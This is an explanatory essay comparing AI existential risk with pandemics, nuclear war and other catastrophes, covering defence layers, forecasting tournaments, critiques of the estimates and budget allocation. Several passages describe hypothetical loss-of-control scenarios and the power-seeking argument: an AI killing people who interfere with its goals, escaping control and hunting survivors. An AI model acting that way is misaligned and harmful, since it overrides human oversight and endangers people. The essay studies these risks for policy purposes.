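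Separate shocks can also combine. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the deadliest accident in aviation history as a small-scale example. After a terrorist attack at one airport, controllers diverted planes to another, which became so crowded that planes had to taxi along the runway used for take-off. Two planes collided there. An expert on bombs and an expert on runway safety could each have understood their own part and still missed the danger. Global catastrophes could combine in the same way.

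### Shared defences

Even risks with different causes may do their damage in similar ways. The classification in Avin, Wintle and colleagues' *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2024), which first appeared in 2018, breaks each scenario into three parts:

- the *critical system* that fails, which is anything humanity needs to survive in its present form, from the human body to food supplies and power grids
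- the *spread mechanism* that makes the failure global, such as air currents, self-copying organisms or computer networks
- the *failure of prevention or mitigation* that allows the first two to happen

Soot and dust from an asteroid impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war could ruin harvests for years, so anyone who compared the three would see the value of producing food without sunlight. Someone who worked only on asteroids might put all their resources into deflecting them and overlook food production.

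The scheme is useful for some AI scenarios. In an AI-assisted cyberattack, the critical systems might be hospitals and power stations, and the spread mechanism would be the computer networks connecting them. Backup systems that work offline would help against both the attack and an ordinary software error. The third part of the scheme also draws lessons from other industries. Avin and colleagues describe how the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident were also supposed to promote it. A government that wants its AI companies to lead the world would face a similar conflict of interest when regulating them.

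Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are more concerned with where people can intervene. They describe three layers of defence. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting, *response* stops it from becoming global, and *resilience* stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. If *c* is the chance that a danger gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience, the probability of extinction is:

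*p = c × g × e*

An engineered pandemic and a loss-of-control scenario get through these layers in different ways. If terrorists release a virus, prevention has failed to stop people who meant to do harm. The virus then spreads in many small steps, which gives governments repeated chances to slow it down. To cause extinction, infected people would have to carry it to everyone else, so it might miss isolated communities and submarine crews.

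Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a scenario in which an AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. They class the origin as unforeseen because nobody in 2020 knew of an algorithm that could behave this way. That label now looks out of date for loss of control in general. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so if one of their systems escaped control, it would be closer to an accident under this scheme, meaning a danger that people foresee but don't intend. The remedies for accidents include fail-safe designs, compulsory insurance and avoiding the technology altogether.

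At the response stage, the AI system might grow in one large jump, or in steps too fast for people to interrupt. At the last stage, it would look for survivors and could anticipate their plans.

| Layer | Engineered pandemic | Loss of control | Defences that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keep dangerous knowledge and materials from attackers | Make systems safe and test them before release | Safety rules for risky research; ways for staff to get warnings to decision-makers |
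| Response | Detect outbreaks early, limit contact, make vaccines | Detect the failure and cut off the system's access to computers | Permanent crisis teams; rehearsed plans; communications that work without the internet |
| Resilience | Isolated communities, shelters and stored food | Few options if the system pursues survivors | Shelters and stored food in less severe AI disasters |

Pandemics and AI crises have more in common in how they are managed than in the technical work they require. A government could use the same practised emergency team for either, though with different technical experts. Vaccines would not help against an AI system unless it used a pathogen, in which case they might be vital.

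The formula also shows why a defence can be worth having even where it usually fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineered pandemic has a 10% chance of starting, a 20% chance of then becoming global and a 5% chance of then killing everyone, which gives an extinction risk of 0.1%. For loss of control of AI, suppose the corresponding chances are 10%, 50% and 90%, which gives 4.5%. Shelters that halved a global pandemic's chance of killing everyone would cut total risk by 0.05 percentage points. If they also prevented extinction in one in fifty AI catastrophes that would otherwise have caused it, they would cut total risk by a further 0.09 points. Most of their value would then come from reducing AI risk, although they would nearly always fail against it. If they had no chance against a hostile system, as Critch and Krueger's account of prepotent AI suggests, that part of the benefit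 would disappear.

### Broad and targeted work

The philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguished targeted from broad attempts to shape the far future. *Targeted* work aims at a particular outcome by a particular route, such as making a certain type of AI system safe. *Broad* work tries to make people and institutions better at dealing with whatever happens, for example through international cooperation or better political decisions.

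Many projects fall in between. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a range from measures against one risk, such as asteroid deflection, through measures against a class of risks, to work on conditions that weaken every defence, such as poor global governance. They do not settle which does the most good per extra unit of effort.

The case for broad work over work on AI alone is stronger for people who think AI makes up a small share of total existential risk. Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe is 5% from AI, 2% from pandemics and 1% from nuclear war, for a rough total of 8%. A project targeting AI cuts that risk by a tenth, or 0.5 percentage points. A broad project that costs the same would have to cut each of the three risks by 6.25% to match it. If the AI risk were only 1%, the total would be 4%, the targeted project would remove just 0.1 points, and the broad project would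 match it by cutting each risk by 2.5%.

Broad work also protects against dangers nobody has identified, a benefit the comparison leaves out. But its success is hard to recognise. Researchers can check whether a shutdown mechanism works on a particular system, but it is much harder to tell whether an international summit made every kind of catastrophe 2% less likely. Broad changes such as closer global integration can even do harm by letting failures spread further.

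### Different remedies for a shared pathway

Even if AI risk involves the same systems as another risk, one programme should not necessarily handle both. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that natural and engineered pandemics might affect the same systems and spread in the same way, yet call for different policies. Monitoring livestock for new viruses, for example, does little to stop a terrorist from making one in a laboratory. Avin and colleagues accept that a measure's relevance to several risks doesn't make it a priority by itself, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter.

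The same problem arises within AI risk. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI development, similar to the international system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. She would combine the two in one framework, but the staff handling each kind of risk would still do quite different jobs.

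Defending against one weapon at a time may work less well against an AI system that can choose its methods. Better defences against pathogens would stop some human attackers for good, because many of them would lack the skill to try anything else, but a very capable AI system might switch to another method. Blocking one method would then reduce the risk by less than that method's original share. Keeping control of the system would block every method, including those nobody has thought of, which is a strong argument for dedicated work on control. The argument is weaker if control is likely to fail at least once, because defences against particular weapons might then be the only protection left. It is also weaker for a system with limited abilities, which might have only one workable plan.

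Integrated work can also give AI too little attention, or address only one of its dangers. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global catastrophic risks 2026* (2026) covers five risks, and the one that concerns AI is its use in military decisions. That choice makes sense for a survey that also includes weapons of mass destruction, but someone worried about loss of control would want much more.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, shows how specialists can cooperate without merging their fields. Its *Converging Risks* (2026) describes a team that works on nuclear war, pandemics, biological attacks and asteroid impacts. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable on risks where AI and biology meet, which it held with the Future of Life Institute in June 2025. Experts in AI, biology and technology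 policy attended from universities, companies and government. Such experts can agree on who should screen orders for dangerous genetic material, for example, then return to separate laboratories to work on vaccines or the control of AI systems.

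## How large is AI risk compared with the others, and can the estimates be trusted?

The best-known estimates comparing AI with other existential risks come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that isn't aligned with human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total for all risks was 1 in 6, so AI made up about three-fifths of it.

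He returned to these figures in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and no risk had changed that much. But he thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions are well below the worst path that scientists had modelled, and the likely range for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide has narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and the foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.

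Ord saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction. Scientists had developed COVID-19 vaccines in a year, when the previous record was ten, yet governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. The leading AI systems had changed from game-playing agents to language models, which aren't agents by nature and are trained on a vast amount of text about human values. He expected people to turn them into agents, and companies have since done so, which makes the change less reassuring. He also thought that racing between the largest technology companies had made things worse, while new government interest had made them better.

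Ord said each of his original estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post from 2020, calls this margin of error surprisingly precise for such a subject. It also points out that "unaligned AI" is ambiguous. Ord mostly described a system that seizes control. He also mentioned deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future, but didn't say whether the 1 in 10 included them. If it didn't, his figure for AI risk as a whole should be higher.

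### The forecasting tournament

One person's judgement is a weak basis for comparing risks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. From June to October they made forecasts, explained them in writing, debated them in teams and revised them.

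Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute paid participants partly for predicting what the others would say. It also offered prizes for good explanations. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table shows the superforecasters' medians for 2100, as Rose Hadshar and the institute reported them, next to Ord's figures for the century to 2120. The pandemic figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

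| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe | Superforecasters: a tenth of humanity dies | Superforecasters: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All risks | 16.7% | 9.05% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The experts put AI first on both measures. AI specialists gave AI a 12% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and a 3% chance of causing extinction, while nuclear specialists gave nuclear war 8% and 0.55%. Because each group was judging its own subject, the gap might partly reflect differences between the two groups rather than between the risks.

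The superforecasters' ranking reverses because they thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear or pandemic one to end in extinction. Dividing their median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe gives about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear war and 1% for engineered pandemics. These ratios are only a rough guide, since the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. But they fit the earlier point that survivors can wait out a nuclear winter more easily than a hostile AI system.

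The superforecasters' 0.38% also leaves out AI takeovers that some people survive, which Ord's 10% includes. One argument the teams gave for a low estimate was that millions of people live in remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Those survivors might still never regain control of their future.

Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, and disagree only about how large the risks are. This is roughly true for nuclear and natural risks, but not for AI. Ord thought AI was 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought it was five times as dangerous. They also disagree about whether engineered pandemics are more dangerous than nuclear war. Ord considered them about 33 times as dangerous, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times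 as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction.

The tournament's organisers had hoped that discussion would bring participants closer together, but it hardly did, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller group of 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. In its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

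### How the forecasters have done so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and AI's progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, superforecasters' probabilities for what happened averaged 9.7% and experts' averaged 24.6%.

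So both groups underestimated AI, and the group that was less worried about AI risk underestimated it more. The other results don't support concluding that the experts are also right about the risk. Over all the resolved questions, experts working in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Experts were further off on some climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and views about long-term risk.

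In a survey after the tournament, both groups thought extinction more likely if AI progressed faster. Assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the earlier ones because fewer people answered.) Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' median was lower than the experts' median without it. Most of the remaining disagreement must be about what advanced AI would do, rather than when it will arrive.

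### Later surveys

Estimates can be unstable even for a familiar danger such as nuclear war. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, according to the study's press release (PR Newswire, *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace*).

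Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1.83% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Any such catastrophe would also kill at least 10 million people, so the forecast for a disaster of at least 10 million deaths should have been higher, but it was lower. The 2022 forecast covered five more years, which explains only part of the difference. The two groups of forecasters may have included different people, and the earlier group made its forecasts in the first months of the war in Ukraine.

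Surveys of AI researchers have much bigger samples but cover only AI. *Extinction of the human species* cites a survey of 2,778 people who had published AI research. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This makes it hard to call the worry a fringe view within the field, but it doesn't show whether the same people would have been equally pessimistic about pandemics.

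The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), compares AI risks with one another. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks. They thought 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual.

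These figures are far higher than the tournament's, mainly because they include much less severe harms. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion (about a thousandth of the world's annual output) or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy around the world. The 18 probabilities can't simply be added together, since one event might count under several headings.

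The order of the risks is more informative. The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities the highest likelihood of catastrophe, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. They put the concentration of power at 18.0%, competition between developers at 16.6%, and AI systems pursuing the wrong goals at about 17%. This last estimate fell to 9% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. Over these five years, the experts were at least as worried about misuse and structural damage as about loss of control. The order might differ over a longer period, since loss of control probably requires more capable systems.

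Saeri and colleagues also leave out context when they say the 2022 tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. That figure was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was an eighth of it.

### Weaknesses in the numbers

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Asteroids have a good one, but advanced AI has none. Astronomers have tracked 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and *Extinction of the human species* quotes an estimated 1 in 120,000 chance that one will hit the Earth in the next century. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous writer titotal explains that the deaths from AI so far can't provide a base rate, because there are too few to establish a trend and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future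 ones that people fear. The small number of deaths is therefore only weak evidence that AI is safe, and it leaves forecasters with little except judgement.

People who volunteer their judgement may not be typical. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on AI risk. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Surveys have a similar problem, since researchers who worry about AI are probably more likely to reply.

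Wording can matter even more. When the institute asked the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another. The second version used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of unlikely events. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, because they were more used to the subject or to probabilities, but nobody had tested this. Participants had also read seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

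Forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median 0.088% chance of extinction from AI, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. This may be a reason to trust the lower estimates, though the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers, which may just mean that they know one another well.

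Ranking risks introduces another bias, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose ten risks each had a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and a forecaster's guesses were typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The highest of the ten guesses would usually be around 3% by chance, about thirty times too high, and that risk would look like an urgent priority. The bias would be smaller if many people independently put the same risk first, but forecasters who have read the same books and surveys aren't independent.

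### The argument behind the high estimates

Where there is no record to go on, a high estimate has to rest on an argument. The usual one for loss of control is that advanced AI systems would seek power, whatever their goals, because power is useful for nearly everything. Joe Carlsmith broke this down into steps and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

- 65% that powerful AI agents become possible and affordable by 2070
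- 80% that people have strong incentives to build them
- 40% that it is much harder to build safe ones than dangerous ones that look attractive enough to use
- 65% that some of the dangerous ones seek power in ways that do great damage

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 14%. Carlsmith's final estimate for existential catastrophe was 5%, so he gave the remaining steps a combined probability of about 37%. Those steps are that the problem grows until humanity permanently loses power, and that this counts as an existential catastrophe.

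In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for the third and fourth steps is too weak. He accepts that power would help an agent achieve many goals, but says it doesn't follow that the agent would pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument also needs the stronger claim that many AI agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

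Defenders often reply that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not dangerous. Researchers have found real cases, such as an agent trained to open chests with keys that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He thinks none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires, and many involve very simple systems. Mathematical theorems on power-seeking suggest that most possible goals favour keeping one's options open, but he concludes that they don't prove the stronger claim either.

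His evidence from language models is less convincing. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. That is good evidence that it understood the morality of the question. But Ord had already suggested that the difficulty with language models is now "making them care" about ethics, rather than giving them enough information about it. A refusal in a conversation can't show whether a much more capable system, acting by itself, would care.

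Thorstad shows that the claim is unproven, not that it is false. How much that gap should lower someone's estimate is also a matter of judgement, and the effect can be large. If he persuaded someone to cut Carlsmith's 40% to 10% and the second 65% to 20%, the final estimate would fall from 5% to about 0.4%, which is close to the superforecasters' median. However, his objections apply only to power-seeking AI, not to risks such as terrorists using an obedient system to design a pathogen.

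### Whether to use the numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on these estimates. They accept that evidence of an existential risk may come too late to act on. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and don't worry much about an alien invasion, which is also impossible to rule out. An estimate of 10% over a few decades would make AI a top priority for any society, so it matters a great deal whether that estimate is reliable.

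In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. That would leave time to notice and correct problems. The tournament's poor record on AI progress doesn't refute this view, because its forecasts were about test scores rather than adoption. Slow adoption would be less reassuring if a system could escape control inside the company that built it, before anyone else had adopted it.

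The usual reply is that nobody can avoid making an estimate. A government that refuses to put a number on AI risk still decides how many officials will work on it, and if it assigns none, it is acting as though the risk were negligible or nothing could be done about it. This answers anyone who thinks that refusing to estimate is neutral, but it doesn't show that the published numbers are reliable. A made-up 10% could lead to worse decisions than admitting ignorance.

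How accurate the estimates need to be depends on the decision. Suppose a small office to monitor AI accidents would be justified if the risk of extinction were above 0.1%, and a worldwide halt to AI development only if it were above 5%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% would both justify the office but not the halt. Ord's 10% would justify both, if his wider definition made no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much more serious for the halt than for the office.

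### What survives a tenfold error

A forecaster who exaggerates every risk by a factor of ten still ranks them in the same order. Such errors may be common, because tournament participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for pandemics and nuclear war.

An error that affects only AI is more damaging. If Ord's figure for AI were ten times too high, the true risk would be 1%, still ten times his figure for nuclear war or climate change but less than a third of his figure for engineered pandemics. The same error would reduce the AI experts' 3% for extinction to 0.3%, below the nuclear experts' 0.55%. It would reduce the superforecasters' 0.38% to 0.038%, about half their figure for nuclear war but nearly four times their figure for engineered pandemics. If the superforecasters had instead underestimated AI by a factor of two, it would overtake nuclear war as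 a threat to a tenth of humanity.

So the estimates can't reliably show that AI is the largest existential risk, but they support the weaker claim that it is larger than natural risks. Even 0.038% is about nine times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes apart from disease. The sceptics in the smaller study gave 0.12%, and a tenth of that is still about 14 times the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth this century.

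Hadshar reports that when the tournament's participants divided an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. But when the superforecasters divided $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, their final answers gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI. They may have favored AI in the first case because they thought it was short of money, rather than because they thought it deserved the most overall.

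## How should a fixed budget be divided among existential risks?

The superforecasters' two answers about money can both be right, because dividing an extra $10,000 is a different problem from dividing everything the world will spend. The second problem is easier to analyse because it assumes nothing has been spent yet. For this problem, Ord proposed in *The Precipice* that each risk should receive money in proportion to its share of the total risk, if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable.

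### The proportional rule

Ord credited the rule to the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had offered it as a conjecture. The proof takes a few lines if returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success.

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* explains why someone might expect logarithmic returns. Suppose a research problem has a fixed difficulty, an amount of money that will solve it, but nobody knows that amount even to the nearest factor of ten. It might be anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion, with each factor of ten in between equally likely. Spending $100 million then gives a one in three chance of success, and spending $1 billion gives two in three. Each doubling adds about 10 percentage points, whatever the starting point. If *x* is the lowest plausible difficulty and *y* the highest,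 then:

*chance of success after spending z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)*

The chance that one more dollar solves the problem is 1 / (*z* × ln(*y/x*)), so it falls as spending rises. In the example, an extra $1 million adds about 0.14 percentage points to the chance of a solution when the field has spent $100 million, but only 0.014 points when it has spent $1 billion.

Suppose there are several such problems, and solving each one removes a risk of probability *p*. An extra dollar spent on one of them lowers total risk by *p* / (*z* × ln(*y/x*)). If a dollar does more good on one risk than on another, the funder should move money to the first until an extra dollar does equal good on both. When the problems are equally tractable, ln(*y/x*) is the same for all of them, so the best division makes *p/z* equal across risks, which means spending in proportion to risk.

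This treats the total risk as the sum of the separate risks, which slightly overstates it because humanity can only be destroyed once. The difference is small for Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3.3%), nuclear war (0.1%) and climate change (0.1%), which add up to 13.5%. If the four risks are independent, the chance of at least one of them occurring is 13.2%.

The rule gives AI about 74% of the budget, engineered pandemics 25%, and nuclear war and climate change 0.7% each. If returns are logarithmic, splitting $10 billion evenly among the four risks would reduce risk only as much as splitting $4.75 billion proportionally.

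If Ord's estimate for AI were three times too high, which he said it easily could be, AI's share would fall to 49%. If it were three times too low, the share would rise to 89%. An error that affected every risk equally would leave the shares unchanged. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk would give AI a larger share than Ord's do. If the money were divided only among AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, AI would get 82%, nuclear war 16% and engineered pandemics 2%.

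The split depends more on which outcome the funder wants to prevent. If that were instead the death of a tenth of humanity, a split based on the same forecasters' medians would be 58% for nuclear war, 31% for AI and 12% for engineered pandemics.

### If AI is harder to reduce

Ord spent much of his book estimating probabilities and very little estimating tractability, although he said priorities depend on both. Critics have objected that there is reason to expect the risks to differ in tractability. Much of the remaining work on pandemics is engineering and policy, while researchers still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold, let alone how to prevent one.

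Suppose AI is a tenth as tractable as the other three risks, so that doubling the money spent on it removes a tenth as much of the danger. The rule multiplies each risk's probability by its tractability, so AI's weight falls from 10 to 1 while engineered pandemics stay at 3.3. AI's share of the budget drops to 22%, pandemics get 74%, and nuclear war and climate change get 2.2% each. A tenfold error in the probability of an AI catastrophe would have the same effect.

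A funder who gave AI 74% in this case would achieve only what the right split could achieve with 56% of the money. But a funder who wrongly assumed that AI is a tenth as tractable would do about as badly, achieving what the right split could with 54%. So neither assumption is a safe default. A funder who thought the two equally likely should use the average tractability, 0.55, which gives AI 61%.

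These losses are also a reason not to fix a separate AI budget many years in advance. Researchers may learn a lot about tractability in that time, and a funder who can't move money between risks can't act on what they learn.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) argues that extreme differences in tractability are rarer than people think. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved each time resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%. With that much, humanity could probably do better than 10% on most solvable problems. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and important problems that easy seldom stay unsolved for long. Most problems worth considering should therefore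 be within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction.

On this argument, assuming that AI risk is a tenth as tractable as the other risks is pessimistic but possible. The argument doesn't cover problems that are impossible or that nobody has any idea how to approach, such as teleportation. One reader of the 2022 post thought AI might be such a problem, and reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw no promising way to attack the core of it. People who think catastrophe is likely because AI is so hard to control have reason to rate AI risk as both more important and less tractable.

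In a note to his book, Ord suggested that a given effort might change the *odds* of a catastrophe by a fixed factor, whatever the odds are. Halving the odds would lower a 50% risk by 17 percentage points, to 33%. It would lower a 10% risk to about 5.3%, and a 99% risk only to 98%. If he is right, work on AI is most valuable to someone who thinks catastrophe is roughly as likely as not, and much less valuable to someone nearly certain of it. For small risks, halving the odds nearly halves the probability, so his suggestion gives almost the same answer as the proportional rule.

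*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to rough calculations of importance, tractability and neglectedness, warns against applying the hundredfold range too freely. In its example, a programme would vaccinate 100 people. Someone then redefines the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone, whom the programme has little hope of reaching. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important. If its tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the programme looks at least ten times better than before, even though the money would still vaccinate the same 100 people.

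The same mistake is easy to make with "AI risk" because the category is so broad. The guide says that no amount of technical research on alignment could reduce the danger from rogue AI to about zero. If such research could remove at most half of Ord's 10%, a funder choosing between alignment research and the other three risks should count only 5%, and the research would get 59% of the money instead of 74%. Work on the rest of the AI risk, such as arms control, would have to compete for money separately.

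It is also easy to overstate how neglected AI risk is by defining the risk broadly but counting current spending on it narrowly. For example, a calculation would do this if it included AI-designed pathogens in the risk but left laboratory security out of the spending.

### If returns fall more slowly

The argument from unknown difficulty covers one-off problems. Cotton-Barratt extended it to fields made up of many different problems, where researchers tend to solve the cheaper and more valuable ones first. He proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" as a rough approximation for such fields. It predicts steady progress when spending grows exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States fit this pattern, continuing at a roughly steady rate while research spending grew exponentially.

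The pattern may not hold for a young field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. In mature fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total, but in new fields it grew with the square root, so returns diminished more slowly. He wasn't sure that counting people was a good way to measure progress.

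Funders also assume that returns diminish at different rates for different work. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy treats the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it assumed that returns diminish more slowly for GiveWell, which recommends charities. Doubling the money halves the value of the next dollar under logarithmic returns, but reduces it by 29% under square-root returns and by only 23% under the GiveWell assumption.

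These differences have a large effect on the division. If the value of the next dollar falls with spending as 1/*z*^η, the best allocation is proportional to *p*^(1/η). Logarithmic returns are the case where η is 1. Square-root returns have an η of 0.5, so spending should be proportional to the *square* of each risk. The GiveWell curve has an η of 0.375. Applied to Ord's four figures, the assumptions give:

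| Assumption | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns, equal tractability | 74% | 25% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Logarithmic, AI a tenth as tractable | 22% | 74% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Logarithmic, even chance of either | 61% | 37% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Square-root returns for every risk | 90% | 10% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| GiveWell curve for every risk | 95% | 5% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

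Nobody has measured how returns diminish for any of these risks, and they may diminish differently than they do for global health charities. But the comparison explains why people who agree about the probabilities can still disagree about whether AI should get most of the money or nearly all of it.

The returns on extra spending sometimes rise at first. A commenter on the 2022 post on tractability pointed out that raising spending on a COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because nobody could have made and distributed billions of doses for that sum, but that going from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a real difference. If a defence against some risk works only once it is complete, splitting a small budget could leave several defences half-built, and the funder would do better to finish one.

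### Survival as a product

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, analysed the problem without assuming diminishing returns on any single risk. They started from the fact that humanity has to survive *every* existential risk, so if the risks are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

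Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 9% × 40%, or 3.6%. Raising the second to 80% instead makes it 4% × 80%, or 3.2%. The five-point improvement is better than the forty-point one because it more than doubles the first chance, while the forty-point improvement only doubles the second.

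In their model, each risk has a baseline chance of survival, *s*, and an *addressability*, *a*, which is how much that chance would rise if it received the whole budget. If *v* is the fraction of the budget that a risk receives, the funder wants to maximise:

*(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × ...*

Spending slightly more on a risk raises this product by a proportion of *a* / (*s* + *av*), or 1 / (*s/a* + *v*), per unit of budget. The next dollar should therefore go wherever *s/a* + *v* is lowest. Elga and colleagues call *s/a* a risk's "complacency", because a high value means either that humanity will probably survive the risk anyway or that money can do little about it.

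Suppose one risk has a survival chance of 0.5, which the full budget would raise by 0.4, and another has a survival chance of 0.6, which the full budget would raise by 0.35. The ratios of survival chance to potential gain are 1.25 and 1.71. The first 46% of the budget should go to the first risk, which makes the two ratios equal, and the remaining 54% should be divided equally. The final split is about 73/27.

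| Division of the budget | Chance of surviving risk 1 | Chance of surviving risk 2 | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 73/27 | 0.793 | 0.694 | 0.550 |
| 50/50 | 0.700 | 0.775 | 0.543 |
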